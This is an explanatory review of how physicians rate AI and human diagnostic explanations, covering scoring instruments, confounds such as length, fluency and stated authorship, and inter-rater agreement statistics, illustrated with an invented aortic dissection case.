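# How fluency, length and authorship affect physicians' ratings of AI diagnostic explanations

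## What physicians grade and what could mislead them

A diagnostic explanation, or rationale, is a doctor's or language model's written account of which diagnoses fit a patient's findings and why. It centres on a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain those findings. Doctors write short explanations when they admit someone to hospital, and longer ones for teaching. The best-known teaching form is the clinicopathological conference (CPC), a published case in which an expert reasons in writing towards a diagnosis that the journal then reveals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has run a series of them since 1923. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) see the value of a CPC more in how the expert handles conflicting data and argues the differential before colleagues than in the final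 answer.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce explanations of the same kind on request. If a case has a known answer, anyone can check the diagnosis against it. There is no such answer for the reasoning, so researchers ask physicians to grade it, often alongside explanations that other physicians wrote for the same cases. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), an account from BIDMC, the Boston hospital that ran one such comparison, describes a typical set-up. Thirty-nine physicians each worked through a case in four stages, writing and justifying a differential diagnosis at every stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 received the same instructions.

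### One case, two explanations

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure reaches an emergency department forty minutes after the onset of sudden, severe chest pain that goes through to his back. His blood pressure is 172/94 in the right arm and 128/80 in the left. His oxygen level, electrocardiogram (ECG), chest X-ray and first troponin (a blood test for heart muscle damage) are all normal. A scan later shows an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

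Before the scan, one writer offers this:

> Aortic dissection is most likely, given the abrupt chest pain through to the back and a 44 mm Hg difference in blood pressure between the arms. A heart attack is less likely with a normal ECG and troponin, but forty minutes is too early to rule it out. The patient needs a CT angiogram now and should not get blood thinners before the scan.

Another offers this:

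> A 61-year-old man with chronic hypertension has acute, severe chest pain radiating to the back. The leading diagnosis is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. His age, sex and hypertension put him at considerable cardiovascular risk, and a normal troponin at forty minutes does not exclude evolving injury. The alternatives, from most to least likely, are pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) and aortic dissection. Pulmonary embolism is less likely with a normal oxygen level and a normal ECG, and pericarditis is less likely without typical ECG changes. The character of the pain and the difference between the arm pressures raise the possibility of aortic dissection, but the normal chest X-ray effectively excludes it. The plan is to start blood thinners, repeat the ECG and troponin at three hours, and request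 an urgent cardiology review.

Most of the long version is true, but it wrongly rules out a dissection because the chest X-ray is normal. A dissection can leave the X-ray looking normal, and without that mistake the arm pressures again suggest a problem with the aorta. The resulting plan is dangerous because it includes blood thinners, which can worsen bleeding from a tear. A grader in a hurry could miss the error because the explanation has a tidy summary, four ranked conditions with reasons for each, and a plan.

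### The instruments

Researchers have several ways to express a physician's assessment as a number. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of scoring that measure different things: the R-IDEA score, the Bond score, a Likert scale and checklists with points per item.

The R-IDEA score is a 10-point scale for how well a written note documents clinical reasoning. Schaye, Miller and colleagues built it at a New York teaching hospital to give trainee doctors feedback on their admission notes (*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, 2021). A grader who applied the scale strictly would give the higher score to the wrong explanation shown above.

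| Part of the R-IDEA score | What earns the points | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for key risk factors, main complaint, time course, and precise clinical terms | 3 | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | Two points for an explicit list in an explicit order | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis (0–2) | One point for one objective finding, two points for two or more | 2 | 2 |
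| Explanation of alternatives (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 | 10 |

The short text loses a point for omitting the high blood pressure. No part of the scale covers whether an X-ray can exclude a dissection, because the panel behind the scale had no access to the full charts. Its members therefore judged whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether it was accurate, but they intended supervising doctors to judge both in practice.

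Both invented texts also score far above the usual trainee note. The 252 notes in the development study averaged 5.75, just under the cut-off of 6 for high-quality documentation, and they averaged only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternative diagnoses. Schaye and colleagues attribute that low score to trainees spending less time on the explanation. A text that routinely explains alternatives therefore earns points that working doctors' notes tend to miss.

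In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, a later paper from the same group, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could score the differential by picking out named diagnoses and ranking phrases and applying a counting rule. Fewer than two diagnoses earn 0, two diagnoses with a ranking phrase earn 2, and anything else earns 1. At a second hospital, the rule reproduced the human scores fairly well, with accuracy (F1, where 1 is perfect) between 0.74 and 0.80. The same approach failed for the explanation items, which seem to require some understanding of the text, and the team dropped it for those items.

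The Bond score, which comes from a 2012 comparison of diagnostic software, is based on how close a list of diagnoses comes to the correct one, regardless of the reasoning given. *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, 2023) illustrates the levels with GPT-4's answers to clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases. A list that contains the exact diagnosis scores 5. Something very close scores 4, as when GPT-4 proposed Lyme disease of the heart but the cause was another bacterium, *Listeria*. A closely related suggestion that might have helped scores 3, a related but unhelpful one scores 2, and a list with nothing close scores 0 (there is no score of 1).

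A list earns a 5 if it includes the true diagnosis in any position. GPT-4 ranked the true diagnosis first in 27 of 70 cases and included it somewhere on the list in 45, so all 45 meet the definition of a 5. Both invented explanations would also earn a 5, since even the long one names aortic dissection, although it dismisses that diagnosis.

A checklist with points for each item can reward both the diagnosis and the reasoning. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 physicians, asked for three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders gave a point for each plausible candidate and up to two points for the correctness of the findings. The best final diagnosis earned two points and a merely plausible one earned one. Sound reasoning about a wrong candidate lost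 no points. Graders using this checklist could catch the X-ray step, because they have to decide whether the finding really counts against dissection. But the explanation would lose only about a point for that finding, another for the final diagnosis, and any points lost on the next steps.

Graders record judgements on Likert scales, which are short ordered scales, often from 1 to 5. The meaning of a high mark depends on the wording of the item. Brodeur and colleagues had physicians mark a proposed test as unhelpful, helpful or exactly right, which ties the mark to what actually happened to the patient. Buckley and colleagues asked about the overall quality of the differential, the justification for each diagnosis, the citations, and how well the text would engage a learner. An item such as "overall quality" mostly records a general impression. The definition alone is not enough to predict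 how the two invented texts would score.

### How a score can rise

Small changes to the two texts show that a score can rise for many reasons. Correcting the X-ray step would make the inference sound, so the score should rise. Adding the man's high blood pressure to the short text adds correct content and raises its R-IDEA score by a point. Repeating that the pain was severe makes the text longer but adds no information. Full sentences and headings would make the short text easier to read without changing its medical content. A writer could also change "most likely" to "certainly" or "possibly". Finally, a researcher could leave the text unchanged and tell the grader that a professor or a chatbot wrote it.

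On a good measure of clinical reasoning, an explanation's score would rise when a faulty inference is repaired or a relevant finding is added, and would not depend on who is named as the author. It is harder to decide whether length, wording and polish should affect the score.

Length is the worst of these problems. The long explanation has more than twice as many words as the short one, and some of the extra words add clinical content, such as the paragraph that considers a clot in the lungs. A physician who prefers the longer text may be rewarding that content or just the length. Graders' comments seldom show which. In *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users*, a study of replies to patients' questions about laboratory results, an expert praised one model's answer as "Very thorough and thoughtful", which could be a response to either. Researchers can adjust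 scores statistically for word count, but the adjustment removes the effect of useful findings along with the effect of padding.

The instruments treat length inconsistently. R-IDEA gives no extra credit for more than two findings per diagnosis. The Bond score favours long lists, since a list of nine, GPT-4's average in the work of Kanjee and colleagues, is more likely to contain the answer than a list of two. Some rubrics for medical students include both completeness and conciseness as criteria, according to the review *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning*.

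Fluency is how easily a text reads, whether or not it is correct. It depends on grammar, order, headings and assured wording. *The detectability paradox*, a study of computer-generated medical reports, defines fluency more narrowly as "linguistic quality and narrative coherence", and its experts scored it separately from accuracy and completeness. Fluency can't always be separated from reasoning. The review of student assessment found 21 studies that evaluated key concepts and professional vocabulary, and R-IDEA gives a point for this too. There is a case for rewarding such wording, because "acute" and "radiating to the back" are concise clinical judgements as well as good style, and a clear note helps the next doctor act on it.

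An AI's explanation can remain well written even as its diagnosis gets worse. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) had two models diagnose 40 rare cases while clinicians removed more and more of the telling clues. A panel of two licensed physicians and two senior interns scored the answers separately on seven dimensions. With the fewest clues left, diagnostic precision fell to 0.45 out of 1, while the communication score of GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, held at 0.88.

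That shows an explanation can be fluent and wrong, but not that fluency misleads physicians. In the paper's example, both models mistook pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, for duodenal atresia, a blockage just beyond it, and defended the wrong diagnosis in orderly, confident prose. Automated judges gave the diagnosis full marks, while the human experts gave it zero. But the experts' form had a separate item for the diagnosis, and a form with only an "overall quality" item would not prompt graders to score the diagnosis on its own.

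Confident or hedged wording can also be part of either an explanation's reasoning or its manner. Hedging means marking uncertainty with "may", "less likely" or a stated probability. In the short explanation, "too early to rule it out" is a hedge and also a correct medical statement. In the long one, "effectively excludes" is confident and false. Graders who reward well-placed doubt are judging the reasoning, but those who just like a decisive or modest tone are judging the manner.

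Belief about who wrote an explanation is the only one of these influences that researchers can largely remove, by not telling graders whether a doctor or a model wrote the text. Removing the name may not be enough, because layout gives clues. For *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, which compared models on blood-count reports, the researchers reduced every answer to plain text, deleted visible reasoning traces and model names, and shuffled the order. Such steps can hide the source, but they don't change length or phrasing, so a blinded grader may still prefer the longer or smoother text, and may guess the author from it.

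### Agreement between graders and the meaning of a score

Reliability means graders agree. Researchers usually report it as Cohen's kappa, agreement between two graders beyond chance, or as the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from the texts rather than from the graders or error. Validity means the score measures what its users think it measures, in this case clinical reasoning.

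A scale can be reliable without being valid. When Schaye and colleagues tried the older version of their scale, which lacked descriptions for each point level, agreement between raters (ICC) on 15 notes was 0.55, with a very wide margin of error. With descriptions telling them what to count, three raters reached 0.84 on 50 notes. But three graders who count findings in the long explanation above will also agree on a score of 10, and all three can miss the X-ray. The developers list as a limitation that they did not test how R-IDEA scores relate to other measures of a doctor's ability. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* describes validity partly as a question about the inference from an assessment to a judgement such as "competent". For a language model, the corresponding inference is from "this explanation scored 10" to "this system reasons well".

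Even a valid grade of an explanation's text would not show whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it states what actually determined the model's answer. A polished argument may have had little to do with that answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) explicitly limits its rubric to the written reasoning and notes that testing for faithfulness would take a separate experiment, such as removing a piece of evidence to see whether the conclusion changes. In the invented case, a researcher could delete the X-ray result and run the model again; if the model still dismissed dissection, the X-ray result had not determined its answer.

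Physicians' grades therefore raise three questions that experiments can answer. Do physicians agree when they grade the same explanation? Can they tell whether a doctor or a model wrote it? Do length, polish, tone or the named author change the score when the medical content stays the same?

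## Comparisons in which AI explanations outscore those of physicians

Clinicians now often rate AI explanations higher than human ones, sometimes by a wide margin. In some studies, the clinicians knew which explanations came from a model. The human authors rarely worked under the same conditions as the model.

### R-IDEA scores on the Healer cases

The study behind the BIDMC account is *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues. Its 20 cases came from NEJM Healer, a collection of virtual patients for teaching and testing clinical reasoning. Each physician worked through one randomly assigned case, according to Healio's *Q&A* (2024), while GPT-4 did all 20. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) reported median R-IDEA scores of 10 out of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for the 21 attendings (fully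 trained physicians) and 8 for the 18 residents (doctors still in specialist training). Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, called this "real reasoning—maybe better reasoning than people" in Medical Xpress' *Chatbot outperforms physicians in clinical reasoning* (2024).

The error rates don't fit that reading well. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reports incorrect reasoning in 13.8% of GPT-4's answers, 12.5% of attendings' and 2.8% of residents'. The residents therefore had the lowest R-IDEA scores but also made the fewest reasoning errors. BIDMC announced that the AI was "just plain wrong" significantly more often, but the large gap is with the residents, since GPT-4's error rate was only 1.3 percentage points above the attendings'. Diagnostic accuracy was similar across the groups.

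Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, on the same 20 cases. The model answered once at each of the four stages of a case, and the researchers counted how many of the 80 answers earned a perfect score.

| Who wrote the answers | Median R-IDEA score | Perfect scores | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
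| o1-preview | 10 | 78 of 80 | no figure |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 47 of 80 | 13.8% |
| Attendings | 9 | 28 of 80 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 16 of 72 | 2.8% |

The scores for GPT-4 and the physicians came from the 2024 study, and no physician wrote anything new for this experiment. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, that two attendings scored o1-preview's 80 answers and a third physician settled disagreements. The researchers describe blinding only for a separate experiment in an emergency department. The two attendings here graded only o1-preview's answers, so there was no second source to hide from them.

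Graders in the later round may have been more generous, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The attendings' median score was 9, so about half of their answers scored 9 or 10. A grader one point more generous would therefore have given full marks to about 40 of the 80 answers instead of 28, still far fewer than the AI's 78. Mixing the old physician answers with the new ones and regrading them all would have shown how much of the gap came from the grading.

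A bigger problem is that 78 of 80 answers received the maximum score, so R-IDEA can no longer distinguish o1-preview from a better model. A full score also doesn't rule out a bad inference, since GPT-4 had already reached a median of 10 while reasoning incorrectly in about one answer in seven. Counting only perfect scores also exaggerates small omissions. The short explanation of the invented case of aortic dissection, which left out one risk factor, would count as a miss, just like a note that scored 3.

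Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those too dangerous to overlook, each writer listed from the triage information alone. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attendings or residents. Only 18 cases had such diagnoses, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, an outside expert, praised the evaluation but thought that models had now saturated these benchmarks. Models do not always get top R-IDEA scores, though. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, a pilot with ten residents and ten cases, the median was 8.5 for a trained version of GPT-4, 7.5 for an untrained one and 7.0 for the residents. The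 model's setup therefore affected scores at least as much as whether a model or a doctor wrote the answer. The difference between the untrained version and the residents was not significant.

### Blinded comparisons in other clinical tasks

Three more recent studies hid the source from the graders, but none covers general diagnosis. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested AMIE, a medical language model from Google, on 100 written eye cases. Five ophthalmologists wrote the cases and a reference answer for each. The researchers had AMIE's structured output rewritten as prose so that the layout would not reveal the source. Nine other ophthalmologists scored the reference answers and AMIE's answers, and AMIE's scored higher on every item.

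| What the raters judged | AMIE | Case authors |
|---|---|---|
| Differential "very appropriate" | 65.7% | 44.7% |
| Differential includes the probable diagnosis | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Investigations comprehensive and appropriate | 88.7% | 56.0% |
| Treatments comprehensive and appropriate | 82.3% | 54.0% |
| Management plan appropriate or better | 84.7% | 74.4% |

AMIE's advantage probably doesn't come from better diagnosis. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 83.0% of cases, and the nine raters did so in 83.7% before they saw its answers. The case authors' figure was 80.3%, which is odd because they had built each case around a diagnosis they already knew. Perhaps some discussed the case without setting out a differential, since they had no prescribed format.

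The widest gaps are on investigations and treatments, where the top mark requires a "comprehensive" set. Although AMIE's answers scored higher on every item of the form, raters preferred them in only 52.7% of pairs when asked to choose. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred AMIE's answer in 36% of pairs, compared with 67% for residents. Raters' comments praised AMIE's completeness but also complained of too many tests and treatments and asked for more focus on the most likely diagnosis.

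*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a study of explanations for patients. Six senior UK diabetes specialists wrote 144 answers to questions about glucose-sensor readings, and a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same questions using a library of guidelines and educational material. Three specialists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The system's answers averaged 4.37 and the specialists' answers averaged 3.58.

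The system scored about one point higher than the specialists on empathy and practical next steps, but only about half a point higher on clinical accuracy and adherence to guidelines. Major safety concerns were rare, with three ratings for each side. The six specialists who wrote the human answers also rated the answers, although none rated their own.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) report the most lopsided result in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. This comparison is further removed from physicians' diagnostic explanations, because it tested audiologists and the raters read whole consultations with a simulated patient. Four audiologists who did not know the source of each consultation gave the AI system an average of 4.30 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for 17 practising audiologists. The system scored higher in all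 58 cases and on 20 of 21 items. The difference was negligible on the remaining item, which assessed whether the consultation avoided made-up statements.

The researchers had developed the system with the same 21-item rubric that the raters used. A program scored practice consultations on the rubric, drew lessons from the scores and turned those lessons into 19 rules for the system to follow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blinding does not remove this circularity, because the raters were marking behaviours that the developers had trained the system to show.

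In the researchers' own automated tests, the underlying model already scored 4.58 out of 5 for coherent clinical reasoning without the rules. The rules produced their largest gain, 1.8 points, on asking about the patient's ideas, concerns and expectations. Much of the system's lead may therefore reflect a well-rehearsed consultation style.

### Time, effort and format

The specialists who wrote explanations for the diabetes study had no formal time limit, and the researchers suggested, but did not require, 150 to 250 words. The specialists averaged 73 words, against 211 for the system. One averaged about 40 and another 191. People with more than ten years of experience who write 40 words about a patient's glucose readings are probably saving time, and the researchers had asked them to write as they would in routine practice. The study is therefore a fair comparison with everyday replies,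 but a poor test of how well specialists can explain the readings when they try. Guo and colleagues found no sign that word count explained the difference in overall quality, but the specialists might still have added better content with more effort.

Physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues worked under tighter conditions, with an hour for up to six cases. Those without access to a language model spent a median of 565 seconds on each case. Residents received $100 and attendings up to $200 for taking part. A doctor working under these conditions has good reason to leave out a finding that seems obvious, even if a grader would give a point for it.

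Instructions can matter as much as time. Sevgi and colleagues prompted AMIE to list every positive and negative finding, give the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and rank the investigations by priority. AMIE then searched the web, criticised its own draft and revised it. The case authors could also look things up, and a senior colleague reviewed their work, but the researchers asked them only for their typical reasoning, in any format. If an AI explanation covers more of the rating form, this may be partly because its prompt asked for the same things. The Healer comparison was fairer in this respect because the physicians had the same instructions as GPT-4.

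The eye-case study came closest to asking humans for their best work, and its readers split almost evenly when they chose between whole answers. This is only a hint that better-prepared human explanations would narrow the gap, because the other studies did not ask readers to make such a choice.

### The enumeration objection

Some of the scoring rules may favour the model regardless of effort. The month after the *Science* paper appeared, Allen Li argued that its rubrics reward listing as many plausible items as possible (*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*). He mainly criticises an experiment in which o1-preview answered questions about how to manage five patients. The model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources.

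Graders used a checklist that rarely deducts points. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does screening for food insecurity, and needless tests lose no points. A doctor who orders only the few tests that matter will therefore score below a model that orders nearly everything.

Li's most vivid example, from the experiment on published teaching cases, is a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The graders marked o1-preview's plan "helpful" even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. Li makes a similar point about the Bond score. On 101 of the teaching cases, o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 66.3% and had it somewhere in its top ten in 81.2%. The lower figure is the better measure of whether the model can commit to an answer.

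The scoring does favor long lists, but that can't explain every case in which AI outscored physicians. GPT-4 also tends to write long lists, yet it scored only 42% on the same management cases, so listing more evidently doesn't guarantee a high score, although o1-preview may have listed far more. The trial by Goh and colleagues offers stronger evidence, because its form asked for three diagnoses and up to three next steps, and a fourth of either could earn no points. Blinded graders scored GPT-4's answers alongside the physicians' answers. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources. The estimated difference was 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2 to 30).

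Those six cases also weaken another of Li's arguments, that o1-preview's lead is largest on the management checklist and "small or absent" where a measure calls for focused judgement. He counts the six cases as an example of a small or absent lead because the difference from physicians was not statistically significant. But the estimated lead was 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so the estimate is imprecise and the advantage could be large. Li's objection to comparisons with physicians whom other graders had scored in earlier studies is stronger. He goes too far, though, in saying that those physicians had different cases, since Brodeur and colleagues deliberately reused the old ones.

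The *Science* paper does not list the additive scoring among its limitations. It does acknowledge that o1-preview did not clearly improve on earlier models in the cannot-miss diagnoses or the six diagnostic cases, and that tidy teaching cases may overstate how well models would do with messy records. It also drops the word "superhuman", which was in the title of the earlier version.

The objection applies only weakly to R-IDEA, which caps the credit for extra findings and alternatives, although that scale also deducts no points for false statements. It applies more to the eye study, whose raters could give full marks for investigations and treatments only if the answer included a comprehensive set.

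### Diagnoses compared without the prose

The emergency-department experiment by Brodeur and colleagues avoids most of these problems. For 76 patients at BIDMC, two attendings and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each produced a differential diagnosis at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission. The researchers reduced every answer to a ranked list of at most five diagnoses. Two other attendings graded the lists without knowing their source. The table shows the share of lists that contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

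| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The researchers found significant differences at the first two stages. Allen Li considers this the paper's strongest experiment but stresses that the model's lead shrinks as more information becomes available. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, another outside expert in the Science Media Centre round-up, points out that the task was to write a second opinion and involved no real-time decisions or patient care. Even so, the graders saw no long lists, smooth prose or flattering label, so these can't explain the result. The result is good evidence that o1 could name the right condition from sparse written information more often than these two physicians.

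However, the researchers got this clean comparison by removing the explanations. A list of five diagnoses does not show whether its author weighed the findings correctly or guessed well. The studies of eye cases and diabetes kept the explanations, which differed in length, completeness and style. If blinded graders in those studies rated the AI higher, a visible AI label was not the cause, provided they could not recognise the AI's writing. They could still have been rewarding sounder inferences, extra clinical content or the way the text was written.

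## How far physicians agree when they grade the same explanation

Researchers who compare AI explanations with physicians' explanations usually ask two or three doctors to grade each text. If those doctors disagree, a text's score depends partly on who graded it. Published agreement figures range from just below 0 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. They vary partly because some tasks are harder to grade than others, but they also depend on the choice of statistic, the number of graders behind each figure, and how much the graded texts differed in quality.

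### Kappa and agreement by chance

The simplest measure is the share of texts to which two graders give the same mark. Graders who give nearly everything the same mark will often match by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if each grader kept the same overall mix of marks but assigned them at random.

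For one experiment, Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians judge the tests that o1-preview proposed for published teaching cases. The physicians gave the same mark to 113 of 130 plans, or 87%, yet kappa was only 0.26. Solving the formula for chance agreement shows why:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.869 - 0.26}{1 - 0.26} \approx 0.82$$

Graders marking at random would have agreed on about 82% of plans. The graders' actual agreement was less than five percentage points higher, out of a possible 18.

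Chance agreement was so high because almost every plan got the top mark. After the graders had talked through their differences, 87.5% of plans stood as "exactly right". An invented split of the 130 plans gives nearly the same kappa, 0.25:

| | Second grader: exactly right | Second grader: lower mark |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: exactly right | 109 | 9 |
| First grader: lower mark | 8 | 4 |

Of the 21 plans that at least one grader marks down in this split, both graders mark down only four. They agree that most plans are good but mostly disagree about which ones are not.

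For the test plans, Brodeur and colleagues used linearly weighted kappa, a version that counts marks one level apart on the three-level scale as half an agreement. This hardly changes the calculation above, because only about two plans ended up as "unhelpful", and weighted and unweighted kappa are identical when graders use only two neighbouring marks.

The *Science* paper gives kappas for six tasks.

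| What two physicians graded | Same mark | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Differentials for teaching cases (Bond score) | 120 of 143 (84%) | 0.66 |
| Test plans for teaching cases | 113 of 130 (87%) | 0.26 |
| Written reasoning on Healer cases (R-IDEA) | 79 of 80 (99%) | 0.89 |
| Answers on five management cases | no figure | 0.71 |
| Answers on six landmark diagnostic cases | no figure | 0.42 |
| Differentials for emergency patients (Bond score) | 496 of 911 (54%) | 0.51 |

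The two figures for the emergency patients don't fit the unweighted formula. The Bond score has five levels, so two graders with the same mix of marks would match by chance at least 20% of the time, and a match rate of 54% would give a kappa of at most 0.43. The researchers probably used linear weights here too, which give a 4 against a 5 most of the credit for an exact match.

Even so, physicians agreed less often on the emergency patients than on the teaching cases, though they used the same scale. A published case ends with one revealed diagnosis, which makes it easier to judge how close a list came. The emergency lists also came from two models and two physicians, so their quality may have varied more. The researchers counted 4s and 5s together in the paper's main comparison, so the disagreements that matter there are about whether a list deserved at least a 4. Neither the match rate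 nor kappa shows how many disagreements were of that kind.

### Scores near the ceiling

R-IDEA is the only score in the table designed for a written explanation of a diagnosis, and it has the highest kappa, 0.89. However, that kappa depends entirely on at most three answers. The final scores were perfect for 78 of the 80 answers and the graders differed on just one, so no more than three answers can have had less than full marks from either grader.

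Kappa would have been zero if both graders had given 79 answers full marks and only one of them had marked down the 80th. They would still have matched on 79 of 80, but a grader who gives every answer the same mark can't agree with anyone beyond chance. If both had given full marks to all 80, kappa would have been undefined, because the formula would have divided zero by zero. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of AI-written case reports, had this problem when it compared clinicians with automated judges. Every text had the same pass-or-fail mark for made-up statements, so the chance-corrected coefficients were undefined.

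A 99% match rate among near-perfect scores shows that two physicians agreed the answers deserved full marks, but it is weak evidence that they could tell a better explanation from a worse one. Schaye and colleagues found an ICC of 0.84 on 50 trainee notes, which is better evidence that R-IDEA is reliable because scores on trainees' notes can vary much more.

Agreement can also look poor when scores fall in a narrow range. On the landmark cases, o1-preview's median score was 97%, so the scores varied little, and there were only six answers to grade. The kappa of 0.42 is therefore weak evidence of how well the graders agreed.

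Because lopsided marks can deflate kappa, some researchers report a second coefficient with it. *RareLens* (2026), which describes a system for rare diseases, reports both kappa and Gwet's AC1 for this reason when measuring agreement between repeated runs of its model. AC1 assumes much less agreement by chance than kappa does when most marks fall in one category. For the test plans, AC1 is about 0.85 if the final marks are used in place of each grader's own.

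The same 113 matches therefore give a poor kappa but an excellent AC1. AC1 is more useful for estimating how often a second physician would give the same mark, while kappa is more useful for picking out the weaker plans, and the physicians agreed poorly on which plans those were.

### One grader or the average of several

For scales with many levels and more than two graders, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation. In its most common form here, it is

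$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{texts}}}{V_{\text{texts}} + V_{\text{graders}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

$V_{\text{texts}}$ is the variation in scores that comes from graders agreeing that some texts deserve higher scores than others, and $V_{\text{graders}}$ is the variation that comes from some graders being stricter than others. $V_{\text{residual}}$ is everything else, such as one grader's dislike of a particular text. ICC(2,1) is the reliability of a single grader's score, and ICC(2,3) is the reliability of the average of three graders' scores.

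Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, another version of the diabetes paper, give both figures. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 for one specialist and 0.529 for the average of three. The second follows from the first by the Spearman-Brown formula, in which $r$ is the reliability of one grader and $r_k$ that of an average over $k$ graders:

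$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r} \qquad r_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.272}{1 + 2 \times 0.272} \approx 0.53$$

Averaging helps because one grader's quirks partly cancel another's. Turned round, the formula gives the number of graders needed for any target. To reach 0.8, a common benchmark for good reliability, the diabetes study would have needed

$$k = \frac{0.8 \times (1 - 0.272)}{0.272 \times (1 - 0.8)} \approx 10.7$$

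or 11 specialists for every answer. The confidence interval around 0.272 runs from 0.193 to 0.342, which corresponds to anything from 8 to 17. The number also depends heavily on what the specialists are judging.

| Quality rated | One specialist | Average of three | Specialists needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 | 0.254 | 36 |
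| Clarity | 0.214 | 0.449 | 15 |
| Personalization | 0.219 | 0.457 | 15 |
| Actionability | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |

These senior specialists were grading answers in their own field, yet they agreed least on clinical accuracy and most on empathy and on whether the advice was practical. They may have found accuracy harder to judge, but the AI and human answers also differed less on accuracy than on empathy, so there was less of a difference for them to agree on.

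The low reliability of scores for single answers doesn't undermine the study's main comparison, because random disagreement largely cancels over 144 answers from each source. The estimated difference between the sources is 0.78 points, with a narrow confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.87. But the scores are not reliable enough to judge individual answers.

The overall ICC also includes the specialists' agreement that the AI's answers were better than their own. If every grader scores AI answers higher than human ones, that gap counts as shared variation between texts, even if the graders can't agree on which human answers are good. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that the gap makes up well over half of the shared variation. When Guo and colleagues looked at each source separately, the single-grader ICC fell to 0.154 among the AI's answers and 0.045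 among the specialists' own. Both figures are low, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

### Why the published ICCs differ so much

An ICC for the average of five graders will be higher than one for a single grader, even if the graders agree no more closely. The Spearman-Brown formula can convert one to the other so that the two can be compared.

In Li and colleagues' audiology study, the ICC was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two, so the average of three such raters would reach about 0.8. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts graded diagnoses and prescriptions, with averaged ICCs from 0.748 to 0.940. In *CLExEval*, two pairs of graders scored AI diagnoses of rare cases, with an ICC of 0.802.

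| Study | Published ICC | Graders averaged | Equivalent for one grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, overall quality | 0.529 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Li and colleagues, overall score | 0.73 | 2 | 0.57 |
| *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, all items | 0.748 to 0.940 | 5 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
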